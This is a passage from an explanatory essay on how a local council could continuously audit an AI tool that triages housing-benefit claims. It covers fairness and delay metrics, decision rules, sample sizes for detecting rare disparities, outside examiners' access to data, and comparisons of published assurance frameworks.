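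The random sample matters because someone who struggles with the council's letters may also struggle to write to the council. But a sample of 30 claims can reliably reveal only common problems. It will miss a fault that affects one claim in ten about 4% of the time, and one that affects one in a hundred about 74% of the time.

Complaints can also reveal what the council should have been measuring. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of people who evaluate products built on language models, found that some start with open-ended inquiry and derive their criteria from what they learn. If several claimants complain that the tool marked their complete claims as incomplete, the council can start counting such cases.

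There is little evidence that monitors work in practice. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 provide no formal evaluation and only nine report a test in live use. The review divides a production system into five parts, from data preparation to business results. No source covers all five, though one of them exists only in systems with AI agents, and only eight sources cover four.

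The council repeats its full set of tests every six months, and sooner if:

- the provider changes the model or a setting, or announces that it will
- the rules on housing benefit change
- the mix of claimants shifts, for example after a large employer closes
- three complaints in a month have the same apparent cause

The first trigger may be stricter than necessary. Narla cites work by Ajarra and Basu (2026) on auditing a model whose owner may keep updating it. They calculate how many labelled cases an auditor needs to check demographic parity, and identify which updates leave that parity intact. If the provider could prove that an update was one of these, the council could skip some of the fairness tests, though it would still need to check for delays.

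### Enough access to check the council's work

An outside examiner needs the individual claims, with names removed, to recalculate the metrics, rather than just totals like those Meta's reviewer received. She also needs the version log, the complaints and a copy of the tool for running her own test claims.

The council has to secure this access before it buys the tool, because it will have little bargaining power afterwards. Galdón-Clavell would make access to documentation, operational data and evaluation results a condition of public procurement. Ragnedda and Ruiu add change logs and incident reports, and want contracts to state whether a public body can leave its provider without losing essential data. Being able to leave would help the council enforce the other conditions, because it could credibly threaten to change providers.

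### One month with a better ratio and longer delays

In March, the tool fails the fairness criterion. The provider responds with an update on 1 April:

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-tracked, interpreter needed | 45 of 100 (45%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |
| Fast-tracked, other claimants | 540 of 900 (60%) | 450 of 900 (50%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Late decisions, interpreter needed | 8 of 80 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
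| Late decisions, other claimants | 36 of 720 (5%) | 63 of 720 (8.8%) |
| Late decisions, everyone | 44 of 800 (5.5%) | 75 of 800 (9.4%) |

A decision is late if a complete claim was still undecided after 21 days. These delays are wrongful because the claimants had already supplied everything the council needed.

The impact ratio now passes, but people who need an interpreter are no better off. The ratio rose because the tool fast-tracked fewer of the other claimants. This sent 91 more claims for a full check, so the queue grew and more people in both groups waited too long. A rise in late decisions this large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.003), but a change in the ratio this large would occur by chance about one time in three.

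An average of the two metrics could show April as the better month, depending on the weights. The council avoids this with a rule that it published before the tool went live:

- An improvement in one metric never excuses a failure in another.
- If repairing one failure would bring back another, the limit on delays comes first, and caseworkers do by hand what the tool cannot do fairly.
- If there are too few caseworkers, the director of housing decides within five working days, after hearing from a panel of tenants, and publishes the reasons.

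The council put delays first because a tenant without benefit can lose her home. Another council might choose a different order, perhaps after asking claimants and staff to compare pairs of monthly results. That council would also have to decide which fairness criteria to enforce, since some cannot all hold at once.

April's figures are complete on 22 May, when the last claims from that month have passed 21 days. They do not meet the delay limit, so the head of benefits restores the March version. That version fast-tracks too few claims from people who need an interpreter, so caseworkers immediately read the roughly 55 it holds back each month. At 40 minutes each, this takes about 37 hours a month.

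The version log then helps the council find a permanent solution. It shows that on 1 April the provider retrained the model on translated documents and raised the cutoff for the fast track. The council runs stored claims through the new model with the old cutoff. The tool now fast-tracks 52% of claims from people who need an interpreter and 59% of the others, a ratio of 0.88, and the queue should return to its March length. If the log entry had been only "April update", the council might have undone the useful retraining along with the harmful cutoff change.

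The rule worked, but it took seven weeks to start. A weekly count of claims in the queue would have given an earlier warning, and running the stored claims before 1 April could have prevented the problem.

### How long a small group has to wait

No rule can respond to a disparity that nobody has detected, and rare outcomes in small groups take a long time to measure. Suppose the tool refers 10% of claims from people who need an interpreter to the fraud team, and 8% of the others. The council wants only a 5% risk of a false alarm if the true rates are equal, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. With two groups of equal size, the number of claims it needs from each is approximately

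$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. The result is about 3,200 claims per group. The smaller group makes 100 claims a month, so the council would wait 32 months. By then the tool would have referred about 64 more people from this group than at the lower rate, and the provider would probably have updated it several times.

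Having 900 claims a month from the larger group for comparison helps somewhat, but the council still needs about 1,900 from the smaller group, which takes 19 months to collect. More common outcomes require far fewer claims. To tell a fast-track rate of 60% from one of 48%, the council needs only about 150 claims from the smaller group, or roughly six weeks' worth.

The council should therefore not rely on the monthly ratio for fraud referrals. About ten people who need an interpreter face a referral each month, few enough for the fraud manager to read every file. The paired test claims are also useful, because their number does not depend on how many people apply. If the tool refers a claim with a translated payslip but not the same claim with the original, the council has found a fault without waiting 32 months for enough claimants, although it still does not know how many real people the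 fault affects.

Merging data from other councils with the same tool would also shorten the wait, but opposite disparities in different towns could cancel out.

### Three existing designs

Several groups have proposed parts of such a method:

| | CSIRO's validator | Galdón-Clavell's evaluation layer | Third-party assurance prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Software inside the system | The deployer, with outside help | Independent experts |
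| When | At intervals the operator sets | Throughout use | Several times, ideally after each stage of development and use |
| Criterion | Conditions defined in advance | Thresholds the organisation sets | Four levels of good practice |
| After a bad result | Feedback and an alert to rebuild | Review and escalation | Recommendations, which the next review follows up |
| Evidence | Examples of existing tools | The Barcelona audit | Two pilots and six expert interviews |

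The *Continuous RAI Validator*, a software design from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, continuously compares a system's outcomes with its ethical requirements and links its feedback to the version in use. It would suit the council's first two metrics. It helps less with deciding what the requirements should be, and CSIRO acknowledges that it works badly for risks that are hard to quantify, which here would include the unclear letters.

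Galdón-Clavell proposes adding continuous evaluation to pre-release assessments, periodic audits and incident investigations. She would make the deployer, which holds most of the records, responsible for it. The results would also show later auditors how the system behaved over time. She recommends thresholds and escalation but gives no numbers or schedule. The Barcelona audit gives a good reason to add continuous evaluation but did not test whether it would have helped.

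In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried their method on real systems. Their prototype has four components: a table of who is responsible for each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each role, a grading table and a report template. Examiners grade the process behind each decision separately from its outcome, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The whole system then receives one of four final grades. The lowest is for inadequate access, so an organisation cannot avoid a bad grade by withholding its records.

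One pilot examined a tool that labelled business documents at a large private company, and the other a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. The researchers interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. They learned that the company had built its tool largely because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI. The company had not properly consulted the intended users, who responded badly to the tool, and the tool never went into use. At the housing agency, a staff member who used the tool wanted to know how it affected people later on but had no way to find out, a problem that linked records would address.

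These discoveries are useful, but they are weak evidence that the method improves anything. Kim and colleagues collected no data on either system's outcomes, so they tested only the half of their method that examines process. They also developed the grading table partly from the first pilot, and interviewed none of the people who needed housing. The six experts mostly found the prototype comprehensive and usable, but one could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with submitting to an outside examination. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, provided part of the funding.

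### Why the work stays manual and lacks targets

A council that adopted the whole procedure would do more than most companies. In 2021, Lu and colleagues found that risk assessment was often a "done-once-and-forget" exercise and that developers relied heavily on manual checks. When two ethical principles conflicted, developers usually followed one and overrode the other without asking the people affected.

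Practice has improved since then. Deng and colleagues report that many practitioners in studies published after 2023 had established procedures for fairness testing, which earlier studies rarely found. But more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give this work less priority than other AI development, and practitioners often have to fit their tests into deadlines set by product teams. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025), based on interviews with 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries, still found inconsistent methods. Deadlines and missing features often took priority over fairness. The two findings are compatible because some studies in the larger review were based on interviews with fairness specialists, while Boufaied and colleagues interviewed software practitioners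 in a wide range of roles.

Vague requirements are another reason for the lack of targets. Boufaied and colleagues give the example of a rule that a loan system must treat applicants fairly whatever their financial background, which is too vague for a developer to test. A developer working on the benefits service could test whether more than 7% of complete claims are undecided after 21 days, but someone with authority over the service has to choose the 7% limit. *Results-Actionability Gap* reports that even the people who run tests on language models struggle to describe a good answer.

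Publishing more metrics will not solve this. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) quotes a practitioner who had no time to search for existing tests: "So usually we end up making our own thing." Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. The council's table makes this kind of selection harder, because each metric has to correspond to a harm and the council chooses it before seeing the results.

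Some of the work will probably remain manual. Naveed and colleagues found that software already handles most detection and alerts, while people still choose the metrics and investigate causes. In the April example, a program could have calculated every number in the table, but someone had to decide that late payments mattered more than the ratio. The council therefore needs to budget for staff time as well as software.

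### Different settings need different criteria

A hospital, a newspaper and a council have different duties, so one method for all of them could easily suppress legitimate differences. More than 100 of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed describe existing tools and guidelines as too general for real projects. Hospitals want tests that reflect clinical guidelines, lenders have their own legal definitions of discrimination, and newspapers worry about editorial integrity.

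*Beyond Bias and Compliance* (Gilbert, Brożek and Brożek, 2023) goes further, arguing that treating ethics as compliance excludes new problems and stops dissenting values from emerging. It is a white paper from a start-up selling a different approach, and it offers little evidence, but the concern is reasonable. If every council had to use the same 7% limit, officials might stop asking whether 7% was right for their town.

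But organisations can share a procedure without sharing a score. The hospital could fill in the same table with missed diagnoses, a different criterion and a doctor as the decision-maker. Both organisations would still have to name the people affected, set their limits in advance and let an outsider check the results. Galdón-Clavell similarly suggests that regulators should require organisations to justify their choice of methods and benchmarks, rather than prescribe a fixed audit.

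This flexibility means that nobody could use the results to rank the hospital against the council, and a careless organisation could set limits so lenient that it never failed. Publishing the limits and the reasons for them would help, especially if similar organisations did the same. For example, a council that allowed 20% of decisions to be late would have to explain why the next town allowed only 7%.

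The table also favours harms that are easy to count. The row without a metric partly corrects this, but a busy manager will probably pay more attention to a number that has just crossed a limit than to a folder of complaints.

### Whether the council should use the tool at all

A tool could pass all these tests and still serve a bad purpose. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen its objective. They want every important audit to also establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. They propose adding these questions to existing reviews, without creating a new agency.

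The council can put them on the first page of its document, before the list of harms. The council would have to state why it wants the tool, what else it considered and what would happen without it. If the tool saves 300 hours a month, for example, the obvious alternative is to hire two more caseworkers. They might cost more but could also telephone people whose claims are incomplete. The council would have to justify the fraud referrals separately, because it can speed up simple claims without them.

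The pilots by Kim and colleagues suggest that these questions are most useful early. An examiner who had spoken to the document tool's intended users at the start could have warned the company before it paid for development.

Asking the questions does not guarantee honest answers, though. The director who wants the tool may also approve its purpose, and a panel of tenants that can only comment on late payments has no say in that decision. The council could let the panel demand a public vote by councillors before the purchase. Giving tenants that power would be harder than calculating any of the metrics, and the councillors could still vote for a tool the tenants opposed.
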